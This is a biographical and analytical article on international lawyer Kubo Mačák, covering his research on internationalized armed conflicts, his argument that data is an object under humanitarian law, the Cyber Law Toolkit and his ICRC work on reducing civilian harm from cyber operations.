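# Kubo Mačák: legal career, editorial work and main publications

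## Legal training and the doctoral research behind his first book, to 2013

Kubo (Jakub) Mačák is an international lawyer from Slovakia and Professor of International Law at the University of Exeter. He works on the law of armed conflict, cyber operations and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Between 2019 and 2023 he worked in Geneva as a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps interpret the law of war. Some older profiles still list that job, but the Weidenfeld-Hoffmann Trust's *Kubo Mačák*, which mentions events of late 2025, lists him as a professor at Exeter and General Editor of the Cyber Law Toolkit, a free online resource on international law and cyber operations.

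His first book, *Internationalized Armed Conflicts in International Law* (Oxford University Press, 2018), began as an Oxford doctorate. It deals with civil wars that legally become international conflicts.

### Why the type of conflict matters

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties fight wars and protects people who do not, or no longer, take part in them. A separate body of law covers whether anyone was right to go to war. GlobaLex's research guide *Researching International Humanitarian Law* reduces IHL to four precepts: leave non-combatants alone, use only lawful means against combatants, treat anyone in your power humanely, and protect the victims.

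The detailed rules depend on the type of conflict. An international armed conflict (IAC) is between states, and the fullest set of rules applies to it. A non-international armed conflict (NIAC) is between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups, and far fewer treaty rules cover it. Mačák (2014) explains in *Internationalized Armed Conflicts in International Law*, the thesis behind the book, that the thresholds also differ. Practically any resort to force between states is enough for an IAC, whatever the governments call it. In 1999 Michael Matheson, then a deputy legal adviser at the US State Department, told a congressional committee that the United States was in an "armed conflict" with Yugoslavia, and noted that modern treaties use that term instead of "war". For a NIAC, the armed group must have a minimum of organisation and the violence must reach a minimum intensity.

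The scale of the killing does not determine whether international humanitarian law (IHL) applies in full. It applied in full to the Falklands war of 1982, which lasted eleven weeks and was fought over nearly uninhabited islands. About 800,000 people died in the Rwandan civil war of 1994, but the international tribunal that tried its crimes classified it as a non-international armed conflict (NIAC), to which fewer IHL rules apply.

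States wanted fewer rules for civil wars than for wars between states. At the 1949 conference that produced the Geneva Conventions, the ICRC proposed that the parties to a civil war should have to apply the Conventions' principles. Most governments rejected this, and the British delegation complained of a threat to national sovereignty. They agreed only to common article 3, a short list of minimum duties that appears in all four Conventions. It prohibits murder, torture, hostage-taking and sentences without a proper court, and requires care for the wounded. The gap between the two sets of rules has since narrowed. An ICRC study found that roughly 90 per cent of the customary rules it identified apply in both types of conflict.

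Two big differences remain, and Mačák centred his research on them. One is combatant status, which protects fighters from trial for taking part in hostilities and makes them prisoners of war if captured. The other is the law of belligerent occupation, which governs territory under the control of a hostile army.

### Prague, Oxford and the tribunals

Mačák earned his first law degree at Charles University in Prague in 2007. He was managing editor of the Prague-based *Common Law Review* in 2006–07, according to an older alumni page, the Weidenfeld-Hoffmann Trust's *Kubo Macak*. He then moved to Somerville College, Oxford, where as a Weidenfeld Scholar he earned the MJur, a taught master's degree in law, in 2008 and the MPhil, a research degree, in 2010. The scholarship programme also supported his doctorate, and he credits it in his thesis with making the project possible.

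According to his University of Oxford biography, Mačák interned at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in The Hague in 2008, and in 2009 he interned at the Rwanda tribunal in Arusha and clerked for the President of the Slovak Constitutional Court. In 2010 he was a visiting researcher in Geneva, at the Graduate Institute and at the ICRC, whose archives he used for his thesis. In 2012 he did research at the University of Bonn and received the Diploma of the Hague Academy of International Law. He joined the University of Exeter in 2013, first as a research fellow and then as a lecturer.

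The trust's alumni page dates Mačák's doctorate to 2013, but 2014 is the better date. His thesis, *Internationalized armed conflicts in international law*, is dated Trinity Term 2014, and its footnotes cite web pages he consulted in October 2014. Oxford's archive record also gives 2014. Mačák still described himself as a DPhil candidate in a paper with sources last accessed in April 2013. He did most of the doctoral research before 2014.

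### The question and the definition

Mačák's doctoral research, supervised by Stefan Talmon, asked how a conflict changes from one type to the other, whereas most scholars who wrote about classification asked what type a conflict was at a given moment. The law blog Opinio Juris discussed the finished book over ten days in January 2019, in its *Symposium on Kubo Mačák's Internationalized Armed Conflicts in International Law* (2019). In the opening post, Mačák (2019) recalled that he had started with the former Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in mind, and had moved on to Libya, Ukraine and Syria by the time he finished. These conflicts followed a broadly similar pattern, in which a government fought a domestic group and foreigners then became involved.

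States rarely classify conflicts in public, and they condemn atrocities without saying which set of rules they broke, so there is little evidence of what states think about this. To find out, Mačák posted a questionnaire on 20 June 2011 to 163 diplomatic and consular missions in London and to the British government's own committee on IHL. Over seven months he received 33 replies, of which 11 were useful. Latvia and Monaco answered that they draw no distinction between the two types of conflict. The British Foreign Office answered that in many conflicts its forces apply the fuller rules for international conflicts "as a matter of policy", which does not mean it accepts a legal duty to do so. Mačák calls the results illustrative at best, and that seems right. The thesis therefore rests mainly on treaties, court decisions and other scholars' work, and a good deal of it is interpretation.

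Mačák defines internationalization as the process that changes the legal nature of a conflict which at first sight is non-international, so that the law of international armed conflict applies to it. The conflict is then an internationalized armed conflict. In the thesis, the law applies "in part or in full", but the slides of a Bruges lecture, Mačák (2024), *Internationalized Armed Conflicts*, omit those words. He rejects using the term for any civil war with foreign involvement, since some foreign involvement has no legal effect, or for any conflict that mixes domestic and international elements, since nearly every modern conflict does.

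### Four routes

Outside intervention is the most common way for an internal conflict to become international. The intervention has to be military, since money or political backing does not make a state a party to a war, and it has to lack the consent of the territorial state. If a foreign army comes at the government's invitation, the conflict stays non-international because no two states are fighting each other. Mačák therefore treats the conflict in Afghanistan as non-international once a new government had accepted the foreign troops. He grants that there are strong policy reasons for the opposite rule, since an intervening power can easily install a puppet government that invites it in, but he thinks the text of the Conventions does not allow that rule. He would deal with such cases by asking whether the invitation was valid.

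In state dissolution, the country breaks up from within during the war, and the former rebels become a state. Under the older view, the law could recognise a new state only once it was stable and permanent, which ruled out recognition in mid-war. Mačák argues that practice since 1945 has relaxed this requirement, both for colonies exercising self-determination, such as Guinea-Bissau in the 1970s, and for states irreversibly falling apart, such as Yugoslavia in the 1990s.

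Article 1(4) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions treats wars of national liberation, in which peoples fight colonial domination, alien occupation or racist regimes, as international armed conflicts. In his thesis, Mačák calls this category practically defunct. His 2024 slides list one possible modern case, the Polisario Front in Western Sahara in 2015, with a question mark beside it.

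The last route, relative internationalization, is "relative" because it changes the applicable law only between the armed group and whoever brings the change about. A government can recognise rebels as belligerents, as happened in the American Civil War. A party can make a unilateral declaration, or the parties can sign a special agreement under common article 3, as they did in the former Yugoslavia. Some scholars think recognition of belligerency has died out, since the last known case of a territorial state granting it dates from the Boer War. Mačák thinks states can still grant it at their discretion.

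### When does a foreign state fight through a rebel group?

A foreign state can also intervene indirectly, through the rebels. The leading case on how much control this requires is the ICTY's trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges against him could stand only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on the relationship between the Bosnian Serb army and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia.

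In 1997 the trial judges borrowed a test from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which in 1986 had considered whether the United States was responsible for the acts of the Nicaraguan contras. They asked whether Yugoslavia had "effective control" over the Bosnian Serb army's operations, decided that it had not, and acquitted Tadić on those counts. In 1999 the appeal judges replaced this with a looser test of "overall control", found the war international and reversed several of the acquittals. Overall control has two parts:

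1. The state supports the group with money, training, equipment or operational help.
2. The state also takes part in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military operations.

The ICJ was not persuaded and in 2007 kept its stricter standard for state responsibility, leaving two international courts in open disagreement.

Mačák argues that the courts were answering different questions. The strict test belongs to state responsibility, which covers whether Yugoslavia must answer for a particular crime by Bosnian Serb soldiers. Whether a war is international depends only on whether one state has used force against another, and a state can use force through a group that it does not command in every detail. Support combined with joint planning is enough for this, while support alone is not, though it may be an unlawful interference. He therefore keeps the ICTY's test for classifying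 conflicts but not the ICTY's reasoning for it. I find this the most convincing part of the thesis, partly because the decisions that relied on overall control to classify conflicts can stand.

### A rebel captured in Libya

Libya in 2011, which Mačák's slides list as an example of outside intervention, shows how the classification of a conflict affects a captured fighter. Suppose government forces capture a rebel in early March, when the unrest is already an armed conflict but no foreign state has joined in. The conflict is non-international, so he is not a prisoner of war. His captors must treat him humanely and may sentence him only after a fair trial, but a Libyan court may try him for taking up arms and for every soldier he shot, even if he obeyed the laws of war.

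On 19 March a coalition of states began bombing Libya with the authorisation of the UN Security Council and against the will of its government. This started an international armed conflict between Libya and those states. A coalition pilot who came down over Libya would be a prisoner of war. The rebel's position is less clear, because the bombing does not automatically change the law that applies between him and his own government. In guidance from 25 March, Human Rights Watch (2011) listed Libya's fighting with the coalition alongside its fighting with the opposition groups.

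Mačák's test for such three-sided wars is operational autonomy. As long as the rebels and the foreign states each direct their own operations, there are two conflicts, and a rebel captured in April is no better off than one captured in March. Once the rebels give up that autonomy and the allies use force jointly, there is a single international armed conflict, and the law governing such conflicts also applies to the rebels.

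Even then, an irregular fighter qualifies as a prisoner of war under the Third Geneva Convention only if he belongs to a party to the conflict and his group has a responsible commander, wears a fixed sign visible at a distance, carries arms openly and respects the laws of war. The ICRC's *Libya, IHL Dissemination* describes thousands of people without formal training taking up arms under the coordination of the National Transitional Council, so the visible sign and the discipline could well have been a problem. If he qualifies, a court may not punish him merely for fighting, but it may still try him for war crimes, such as killing a captive.

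An international conflict may become non-international again if the rebels win and the foreign forces stay on with the new government's consent. Mačák and Noam Zamir (2012) argued in *The applicability of international humanitarian law to the conflict in Libya* that international law has no acceptable test for this change. Mačák left the subject out of his thesis but covered it in the book.

### Why give rebels combatant status at all?

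Governments do not want to promise immunity to people who might rebel. Mačák replies that states have repeatedly extended it to some irregular fighters, including the partisans of the Second World War, since the Brussels Declaration of 1874, a draft code that never came into force. He also argues that a rebel who faces the same murder charge whether or not he spares civilians has less reason to spare them.

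He also points out that amnesties follow most modern conflicts, and takes this as a sign that states care less about prosecuting mere participation than they claim. This evidence is only suggestive, because a government that grants an amnesty as part of a postwar settlement was free to refuse one, and combatant status would remove that freedom. In his closing *Symposium* post (2019), Mačák repeats that amnesties create no new status in civil wars and that his argument covers only participation in the fighting, never atrocities.

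He also insists that the immunity only bars prosecution. On his reading, IHL gives nobody a right to kill, and the domestic ban on killing still applies. One symposium contributor had suggested that lawful acts of war lose their criminal character altogether. Mačák replied that this would require a positive authority to commit them, which IHL does not provide. Citing the drafting records, he argues that delegates used the treaty phrase about a combatant's "right to participate directly in hostilities" to avoid more controversial terms.

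### Occupation as the other test

Mačák chose to study occupation and combatant status because both are parts of the law of international armed conflict that seem to make no sense inside a single country. He reasons that if even these rules can apply to internationalized conflicts, the rest probably can too. Occupation is arguably the harder test, since its rules presuppose two states with separate territories and populations.

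Nationality causes the most trouble because Article 4 of the Fourth Geneva Convention protects civilians in the hands of a state "of which they are not nationals", and in a war that began within one country, captor and captive often share a nationality. Tadić and his Bosnian Muslim victims were all nationals of Bosnia and Herzegovina. The appeal judges relied on allegiance instead and treated the victims as protected persons because they owed allegiance to the other side.

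Mačák defends this approach but concedes that the stricter reading is reasonable. He cites other articles of the same Convention that protect people against their own state or refer to allegiance, and he appeals to the Convention's humanitarian purpose. The cited articles also support the stricter reading, since they show that the drafters knew how to write "allegiance" when they meant it, so his defence has to rest mainly on the Convention's purpose.

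Mačák argues that the rules for civil wars cannot protect these people instead, because those rules cease to apply once a conflict has become international, leaving no fallback protection. This seems too strong. By his own account in the thesis, the ICTY has consistently held that common article 3 applies as customary law in both types of conflict, so its minimum protections would remain. His stronger point is that this minimum is not enough, which the reversed acquittals in Tadić's case support.

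### Reviews and replies

Two leading journals published reviews of the book in 2020. Michael Matheson (2020), the former State Department lawyer quoted in Mačák's thesis, was by then at George Washington University Law School and wrote for the *American Journal of International Law*. Andrea Harrison (2020), an ICRC lawyer, wrote for the *International Review of the Red Cross*. Harrison recommends the 2019 symposium as an "excellent discussion" of many of the book's concepts and arguments. The symposium covers the main objections in detail and includes Mačák's answers to several of them.

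In 2015 Tristan Ferraro, a legal adviser at her employer, the ICRC, had announced that the organisation was giving up the term "internationalized internal armed conflict" because it might misleadingly suggest a third category of conflict or imply that the law of international armed conflict governs the whole situation. Mačák replied in the symposium that he does not propose a third category. He compared the subject to naturalization, where citizens and foreigners are the only two categories but it still makes sense to study how people move from one to the other, and whether naturalized citizens have quite the same position as other citizens. Susan Breau, a law professor at the University of Victoria, was relieved that he did not propose a third category. In her *Symposium* post, Breau (2019) would have preferred one body of law for all wars, but she accepted that the distinction between international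 and non-international conflicts will remain and welcomed his middle way for wars with several parties.

In the book, Mačák describes a merged conflict as a single international armed conflict with three parties: the territorial state on one side, and the foreign state and the armed group on the other. Katharine Fortin of Utrecht University objected in her *Symposium* post (Fortin, 2019) that on the ICRC's view the foreign state absorbs the group, which leaves two parties. Mačák's version raises the group's legal standing against the will of the government it is fighting, whereas in comparable cases, such as recognition of belligerency, the government has consented in some form.

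Mačák answered that classifying the conflict and deciding who has legal personality are separate questions. A group that keeps some autonomy keeps its limited personality and could even be an occupying power in its own right, while a group that gives up all its autonomy is absorbed, as the ICRC holds. This narrows the disagreement considerably, since the three-party war now exists only where a group has lost some but not all of its independence. It also makes the theory harder to apply, because someone has to establish how much autonomy a group has kept, usually during a war. He did not address the point about consent.

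He also did not take up Fortin's other question, which was whether armed groups can carry out the duties that come with an IAC, such as running proper prisoner-of-war camps. In the book he had dismissed this worry, arguing that combatant status for rebels binds only the states they fight and puts no new duties on the group. Fortin replied that if the law applies equally to both sides, the group must take on the duties as well. Her argument is stronger, and Mačák's own thesis supports it, because he relies there on the same principle of equality to argue that rebels should have combatant status.

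## Exeter from 2013 to 2019: writing on cyber operations and the Cyber Law Toolkit

Mačák became a Lecturer at Exeter in 2013, a Senior Lecturer in 2016 and an Associate Professor in 2019. Until 2016 he also led the law school's mooting programme, in which students argue invented cases before a mock court. His University of Exeter staff profile, *Professor Kubo Mačák*, lists his modules as Constitutional and Administrative Law, Public International Law, and International Law, Conflict and Strategy.

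He turned his doctorate into the 2018 book and co-edited a special issue of the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law* with Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne, on how IHL relates to general international law. He wrote the commentary on Article 43 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the core provision on the Court's procedure, for a 2019 Oxford University Press volume. He contributed to the Woomera Manual, a project on the law of military operations in space, working on state responsibility. He also developed a second specialism in cyber operations, meaning actions taken through computer systems or networks to affect, enter or gather data from other systems.

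### Can an army attack data?

The rules on the conduct of hostilities govern whom and what a party to a conflict may attack, and what precautions it must take. They rest on the principle of distinction, under which parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. All other objects are civilian. This test works well enough for bridges and barracks, but it was written in 1977 without databases in mind.

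In 2013 a group of experts led by Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College published the *Tallinn Manual*, which sets out 95 rules on how international law applies to cyber warfare. They worked under the auspices of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn. Most of them concluded that data is intangible and therefore not an object, relying on a 1987 ICRC commentary that describes an object as something "visible and tangible". A minority objected that this would leave valuable civilian datasets unprotected.

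Mačák sided with the minority, arguing that data is already an object under existing law. By November 2013 he was presenting this argument, first in Exeter and then at a conference in Jerusalem. The resulting article, Mačák (2015), *Military Objectives 2.0*, appeared in that year's first issue of the *Israel Law Review*.

### Deleting a population register

Suppose two states are at war and one side's cyber unit deletes the other's civilian population register, including the backups. The servers still work and need no replacement parts, but people can no longer use the official record to prove a birth, a marriage or an address.

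On the Tallinn majority's reading, the unit has destroyed no object. Its operation would count as an attack only if it foreseeably hurt people, damaged physical things or left the system needing new components. Otherwise the unit does not have to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain, or take the precautions that an attack requires. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a survey for the UN's disarmament research institute, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) note that military operations short of an attack must still respect distinction and the duty of constant care to spare civilians. It is hard to see what distinction adds here, though, since something that is not an object can be neither a civilian object nor a military objective.

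On Mačák's reading, the register is an object, so the unit has to apply the test in Article 52(2). An ordinary register contributes nothing to military action, so it is a civilian object and deleting it is an unlawful attack. The answer could change if the army used the register to call up conscripts, because a civilian object can become a military objective through its use. The attacker would then need to expect a definite advantage from wiping it and weigh that against what civilians would lose.

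Burning a paper population register would destroy a civilian object under any reading of the law, and it is odd for the same records to lose that protection when a government digitises them. Mačák makes the general point, using a hospital's electronic health records as his example. The register is a harder case for the Tallinn majority, because the experts protected medical data through a separate rule, whether or not tampering with it amounts to an attack, and no comparable rule obviously covers a population register.

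### Mačák's reading of the treaty

The 1987 commentary is weak support for the majority's view. Mačák found that the word "computer" appears in it only twice, once in a remark that a computer could store all the law of armed conflict and once in a passage rejecting electronic identity cards. The phrase "visible and tangible" is very little help on data, because the commentary uses it to separate things from aims, such as victory or breaking civilian morale. If an enemy's aims were lawful targets, an attacker could justify destroying almost anything.

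Mačák argues that "object" need not keep its 1977 meaning. He relies on a 2009 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held that generic terms in treaties of continuing duration are presumed to evolve in meaning. He adds that the equally authoritative French and Spanish texts of the Protocol use the word *bien*, which several French-speaking legal systems also apply to intangible property. In this part of the Protocol, an object is something that can be destroyed, captured or neutralised. This can happen to data, and it is possible to check whether it has.

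He also considers a compromise in which data could be a military objective without being an object. Article 52(2) leaves room for this because its definition begins "In so far as objects are concerned". He rejects the compromise because the only other military objectives that are not objects are people. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on combatant status or direct participation in hostilities, and neither test makes sense for data.

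His last argument is that the Protocol exists to protect civilians better, and leaving data out allows armies to destroy more. His example is from April 2013, when Syrian hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House, and the US stock market briefly lost $136 billion in value. The example is not a good one, because the hackers destroyed no data and, by Mačák's own account, mere misuse of data might not count as harm in the relevant sense.

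### Schmitt's objections

Mačák answers two objections from Schmitt's earlier writing. One is that deleting data without physical consequences resembles psychological operations, which the targeting rules do not cover. Mačák replies that morale is subjective, whereas a dataset, like a bridge, is either intact, damaged or gone.

The other objection was that states would never accept so broad a rule, since deleting an innocuous e-mail would become an unlawful attack on a civilian object. Mačák accepts that deliberately destroying one harmless civilian e-mail would probably be unlawful, but says the same of a paper letter. Armies do not mount operations against single letters, and if one burns when they hit a military post, the rule of proportionality covers the loss. This answers the point about e-mails well but leaves open how much harm an attack requires. Mačák says he considers only whether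 data can suffer harm at all, so his article does not settle whether deleting a register that staff restore from a backup within the hour would be an attack.

Schmitt, who by then also held a chair at Exeter and had commented on a draft of the article, replied in the same issue with *The Notion of ‘Objects’ During Cyber Operations* (2015). He accepted that data may come to count as an object, but held that the law had not developed that far as of 2014. He was also answering Heather Harrison Dinniss, who had argued in the same issue that program code is an object. Mačák went further and also counted content such as tax records.

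Mačák anticipates the point about timing in his article. He argues that a lack of state practice does not make an interpretation wrong, and notes that the Tallinn experts had accepted, without citing any practice, that a group organised entirely online could be an organised armed group. This shows that the experts were inconsistent, but not that states in 2014 regarded data as an object. His evidence on that is thin. It consists of a 2006 US military definition of network attack, withdrawn by 2012, that included destroying information, and a press report of a secret directive with similar wording.

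### Where states and the ICRC stand

States have since begun to take sides. By the end of 2025, Biggio and Kastelic counted 36 with a published national position, an official statement of how a state thinks international law applies to cyber activities. Only 11 of them had addressed the status of data:

| View | States |
|---|---|
| Data is an object | 7 |
| Data is not an object | 2 |
| The question needs more study | 2 |

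France, Germany and Costa Rica are among the seven. Israel and Denmark take the opposite view but accept that an operation against data can still be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things.

The ICRC said in a 2019 paper, which Biggio and Kastelic still use as its position, that the question "remains unresolved" but that excluding essential civilian data would leave "an important protection gap". Its examples include social security data, tax records and election lists, and a population register would fit easily among them. The ICRC's view is narrower than Mačák's, which also covers the innocuous e-mail.

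The earliest national position on data that Biggio and Kastelic cite is France's, from 2019, so Schmitt's caution about the law in 2014 looks justified. Most of the states that have stated a position since have moved towards Mačák's view, but eleven states are still far too few to call the matter settled.

Whether data is an object also matters when a data centre is bombed. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, October 2026) examines the legal questions raised by Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centres. If data is not an object, the loss of civilian records stored in the building is not in itself damage to a civilian object, and only damage to the building and its equipment counts.

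### Who should make the rules?

Most states' silence on data is part of a wider problem. In *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules*, which the *Leiden Journal of International Law* published online on 18 July 2017, Mačák argues that states had largely stopped making law for cyberspace and should start again.

Mačák bases the diagnosis on how governments had behaved. They showed little enthusiasm for a general treaty when France proposed one in 1996, or for the codes of conduct that China and Russia put forward in 2011 and 2015. They rarely gave legal opinions on disputed points, and even the US military's *Law of War Manual* of 2015, which has a chapter on cyber operations, addresses almost none of them. They also preferred "norms" to rules. A UN group of government experts recommended 11 voluntary norms in 2015, but a state that breaks one does not incur the legal responsibility it would for breaking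 a rule of international law.

Where states had not set rules, others proposed them. Microsoft proposed six norms for states in 2014 and called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" in 2017. The Tallinn project published a second manual in 2017, whose 154 rules also cover peacetime. Mačák thinks such texts are useful as laboratories in which states can see what they would be willing to accept, but he insists that only states can turn them into law. This helps to reconcile the article with his 2015 article, which argued that interpretation need not wait for state practice. A scholar's interpretation can be one of the proposals that states later accept or reject.

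Mačák draws encouragement from two precedents. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left much of the detail to recommendations, and some of these became binding in an environmental protocol in 1991. The first nuclear power plant opened in 1954, and for three decades states relied mostly on non-binding safety standards before they adopted conventions. Mačák concedes that states drove both processes themselves, unlike the cyber initiatives. The nuclear precedent is also weaker because the first two conventions date from 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, which probably did as much to bring them about as the gradual development of standards.

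He thought the moment was right because states were getting better at identifying attackers, and rules do little good if victims cannot tell who broke them. By 2017, the United States had publicly blamed North Korea for hacking Sony and Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee. He acknowledged that governments may overstate this ability in order to deter attacks. He had dealt with the legal side of attribution in a 2016 article on when a state is responsible for cyber operations by non-state actors.

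His programme has three stages:

1. In the short term, states should say publicly how they think existing law applies.
2. In the medium term, they should overcome their aversion to treaties, perhaps building on bilateral deals such as the 2015 agreement between the US and China on cyber espionage.
3. In the long term, they could negotiate wider treaties, starting with definitions and with threats to everyone, such as botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

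The 36 national positions show that the first stage is well under way, but progress beyond it has been slow. Biggio and Kastelic report that, on IHL, the UN working group that finished in 2025 did no more than acknowledge that more states had expressed a view.

### How the Toolkit began

Mačák's next project was meant to help government lawyers understand how the law applies to actual incidents, which they need to know before they can state a view. The University of Exeter's *International Cyber Law in Practice* describes plenty of academic interest in the subject but a gap in practitioners' understanding of what it means for their work, and cites the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks as reasons to close that gap. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council funded the project with £19,271 from April 2018 to March 2019. Mačák led it, with the CCDCOE and the Czech National Cyber and Information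 Security Agency (NÚKIB) as partners.

The team held a pilot workshop on 29 May 2018, alongside the CCDCOE's annual conference, and finished a first draft with 13 scenarios on 15 October. Participants at a second workshop in Exeter in February 2019 went through the draft during peer review. The Cyber Law Toolkit was formally launched in Tallinn on 28 May 2019, according to its website, and a Chinese launch followed in Wuhan on 2 November.

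The project now has six partner institutions: the University of Exeter, the CCDCOE, NÚKIB, the ICRC (which Mačák joined as a legal adviser in 2019), the US Naval War College and Wuhan University.

### From facts to law

Each scenario in the Cyber Law Toolkit starts with keywords and invented facts, followed by similar real incidents and a legal analysis in numbered paragraphs. *Scenario 12* covers the dispute over data. In it, one side in an armed conflict targets the other's datasets. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, lists these as military data, essential civilian data and data used for propaganda. The analysis first addresses whether the definition of military objectives applies at all, then whether data is an object. It notes how far the law is unsettled and sets out both main approaches, although the Toolkit's General Editor had argued for one of them in print.

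The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Talk:Scenario 12* records a peer reviewer's proposal to start the analysis instead with whether each operation is an attack and, if not, what other rules of IHL apply. The order matters because a lawyer who decides early that deleting data is not an attack may never consider whether the data is an object.

In Scenario 36, a later scenario very similar to the population register case, volunteer hackers erase a nation's birth records, their backups and the software that processes document requests. ComplexDiscovery's *When hacktivists join the fight* reports the conclusion that this is a prohibited attack on a civilian object under the interpretation that most published state positions support. Given the numbers above, "most" must mean most of the few states that have taken a side.

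Mačák is responsible for the Cyber Law Toolkit as a whole, but not all of its legal conclusions are his. The core team also includes Tomáš Minárik of NÚKIB as Managing Editor and Otakar Horák of the CCDCOE as Scenario Editor, and more than 30 peer reviewers have commented on the material. Since September 2019 the editors have invited outside authors to submit scenarios, offering an honorarium for those they accept. These authors write the analysis in their scenarios, and reviewers and editors then check it.

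### Growth, prizes and use

The Toolkit had grown from 13 scenarios to 28 after its October 2022 update. By September 2025, ComplexDiscovery counted 35 scenarios, nearly 80 real incidents and 35 national positions, plus the common positions of the African Union and the European Union. Maddern (2026), in *Cyber Law Toolkit releases 2026 update and opens call for new scenarios*, reported more than 80 incidents and three scenarios added that September, which took the numbering to 39. One concerns how far states must separate military from civilian networks in peacetime, another whether a sustained online campaign of threats and surveillance can amount to torture, and the third an AI cyber defence agent.

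In 2025 the Toolkit won the American Society of International Law's Jus Gentium Award, given each year to the best free, non-commercial online resources on international and non-US law. Earlier winners include the ICRC's database of customary IHL and the United Nations Digital Library, according to Exeter Law School's *Cyber Toolkit receives prestigious award* (2025).

Mačák, Minárik and Horák were finalists in January 2026 for a Cyber Policy Award in the International Partnership category. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Announcing Finalists for the Third Annual Cyber Policy Awards* (2026) cites their leadership of the Toolkit. The award went to the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative, which organises private-sector help for Ukraine, according to the institute's *Cybersecurity Community Celebrates Winners of Third Annual Cyber Policy Awards* (2026).

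It is harder to find evidence that governments use the Toolkit than evidence that it is well regarded. The University of Exeter's *Key international cyber law resource wins prestigious prize* states that officials consult the Toolkit when they draft policy or rules of engagement, but names no government. One documented case is the Czech Republic, whose February 2024 *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* lists the Toolkit in its introduction, with the Tallinn Manual and the Oxford Process, among the academic projects whose views its consultations reflected. NÚKIB helped to write that paper and is also one of the Toolkit's partners, so the mention is weaker evidence than one from an unconnected government. The paper also does not adopt Mačák's view that data is an object under IHL. Its section on IHL describes an attack in terms of injury, death, damage and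 destruction, and leaves the question about data open.

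## Legal adviser at the ICRC, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 Mačák moved to Geneva to become a legal adviser at the ICRC, where he stayed until 2023. According to the London Conference's *Dr Kubo Mačák*, a short biography from those years, he worked simultaneously for the Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit, which deals with how parties to a conflict fight, and the Commentaries Unit, which works on the ICRC's guides to the Geneva Conventions.

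ICRC legal advisers work out how IHL applies to their subjects and try to persuade governments and armed forces to apply it that way. The subjects can be broad. Laurent Gisel, who led the cyber team until 2020, also covered urban warfare and outer space, according to his biography in Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2020), *Twenty years on*. Mačák wrote mostly about cyber operations. The ICRC's blog lists six posts by him. Five are on that subject, including one on cyber attacks against hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the sixth is about whether a captor who cannot feed prisoners of war must release them.

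The four short papers that Mačák helped to launch in 2023 set out the ICRC's own views, according to its *International humanitarian law and cyber operations during armed conflicts*. Mačák's *Will the centre hold?* (2023), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, carries a notice that its opinions are not necessarily the ICRC's, but it does contain some official positions. For example, Mačák reports the ICRC's view that IHL neither forbids civilians to take part in hostilities nor gives them a right to do so. Elsewhere in the article, he marks arguments as his own.

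### The updated Commentaries

The ICRC's Commentaries explain the Geneva Conventions article by article. The original set dates from the 1950s, and the ICRC has been replacing it with versions that take account of later practice, court decisions and scholarship. It published the new Commentary on the First Convention in 2016, on the Second in 2017 and on the Third, which covers prisoners of war, in 2020. ICRC lawyers and outside specialists write the drafts, practitioners and academics from different regions review them, and an editorial committee finalizes the text.

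A Commentary does not bind anyone, since only states can make or change a treaty. Lawyers still rely heavily on these texts, as the Tallinn experts did on the 1987 commentary in the dispute over data.

Mačák's own contribution to the updated Commentaries is hard to measure. The Weidenfeld-Hoffmann Trust says he contributed to them and attributes the new Commentary on the Fourth Convention, which protects civilians, to "his team", but it does not list the provisions he worked on. That Commentary appeared in late 2025, about two years after he left, so the trust is presumably crediting work he did before leaving. In 2022 he published an article in the *Israel Yearbook on Human Rights* on how human rights law bears on the interpretation of the Fourth Convention, so he was at least working on the subject.

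### Keeping malware away from civilians

In January 2020 the ICRC brought experts to Geneva for two days to discuss how armed forces could reduce the harm their cyber operations do to civilians. Mačák prepared the report with Ewan Lawson, then the ICRC's military adviser on cyber matters: *Avoiding Civilian Harm from Military Cyber Operations During Armed Conflicts* (Lawson and Mačák, 2021). They also summarised the findings in a blog post, *Avoiding civilian harm during military cyber operations* (Mačák and Lawson, 2021).

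The experts treated cyber operations as an ordinary part of modern military power, which armies should plan with the procedures they already use for bombs and shells. Those procedures need some adaptation, because networks change quickly and connect to one another in ways that an attacker may not see. One of the precautions they recommended is "system-fencing", which stops malware from running unless it finds a precise match with its target. Suppose an army wants to disable the computers behind an enemy's air-defence radars:

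1. Its operators study the radar network and find out what else connects to it.
2. They identify features that only the radar computers have, such as an unusual combination of hardware and software.
3. They write a check for those features into the malware.
4. If the malware spreads to a hospital, the check fails and the malware does nothing there.

The operators can add a "geo-fence", which confines the malware to a certain range of internet addresses, and a "kill switch", which disables it after a set time or on a remote command.

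These measures deal with malware that reaches the wrong computer. They do not help if the intended target also does civilian work, for instance because the radars supply data to civil air traffic control. Malware that worked as intended would then still endanger passengers, and the commander would have to weigh that danger against the military advantage. Fencing also depends on accurate reconnaissance, and it does not apply when operators take direct control of a system without using malware. Mačák and Lawson say that safety in those operations depends on sound decision-making. They also note that states rarely publish details of how they run cyber operations, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone follows this advice.

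The defending side also has duties. It should know how its systems depend on one another so that it can restore them after an attack, and it should avoid making civilian services rely on systems that an enemy may lawfully target. Armies often build separate networks to protect themselves, which can also keep the damage away from civilians.

### Old principles in a new setting

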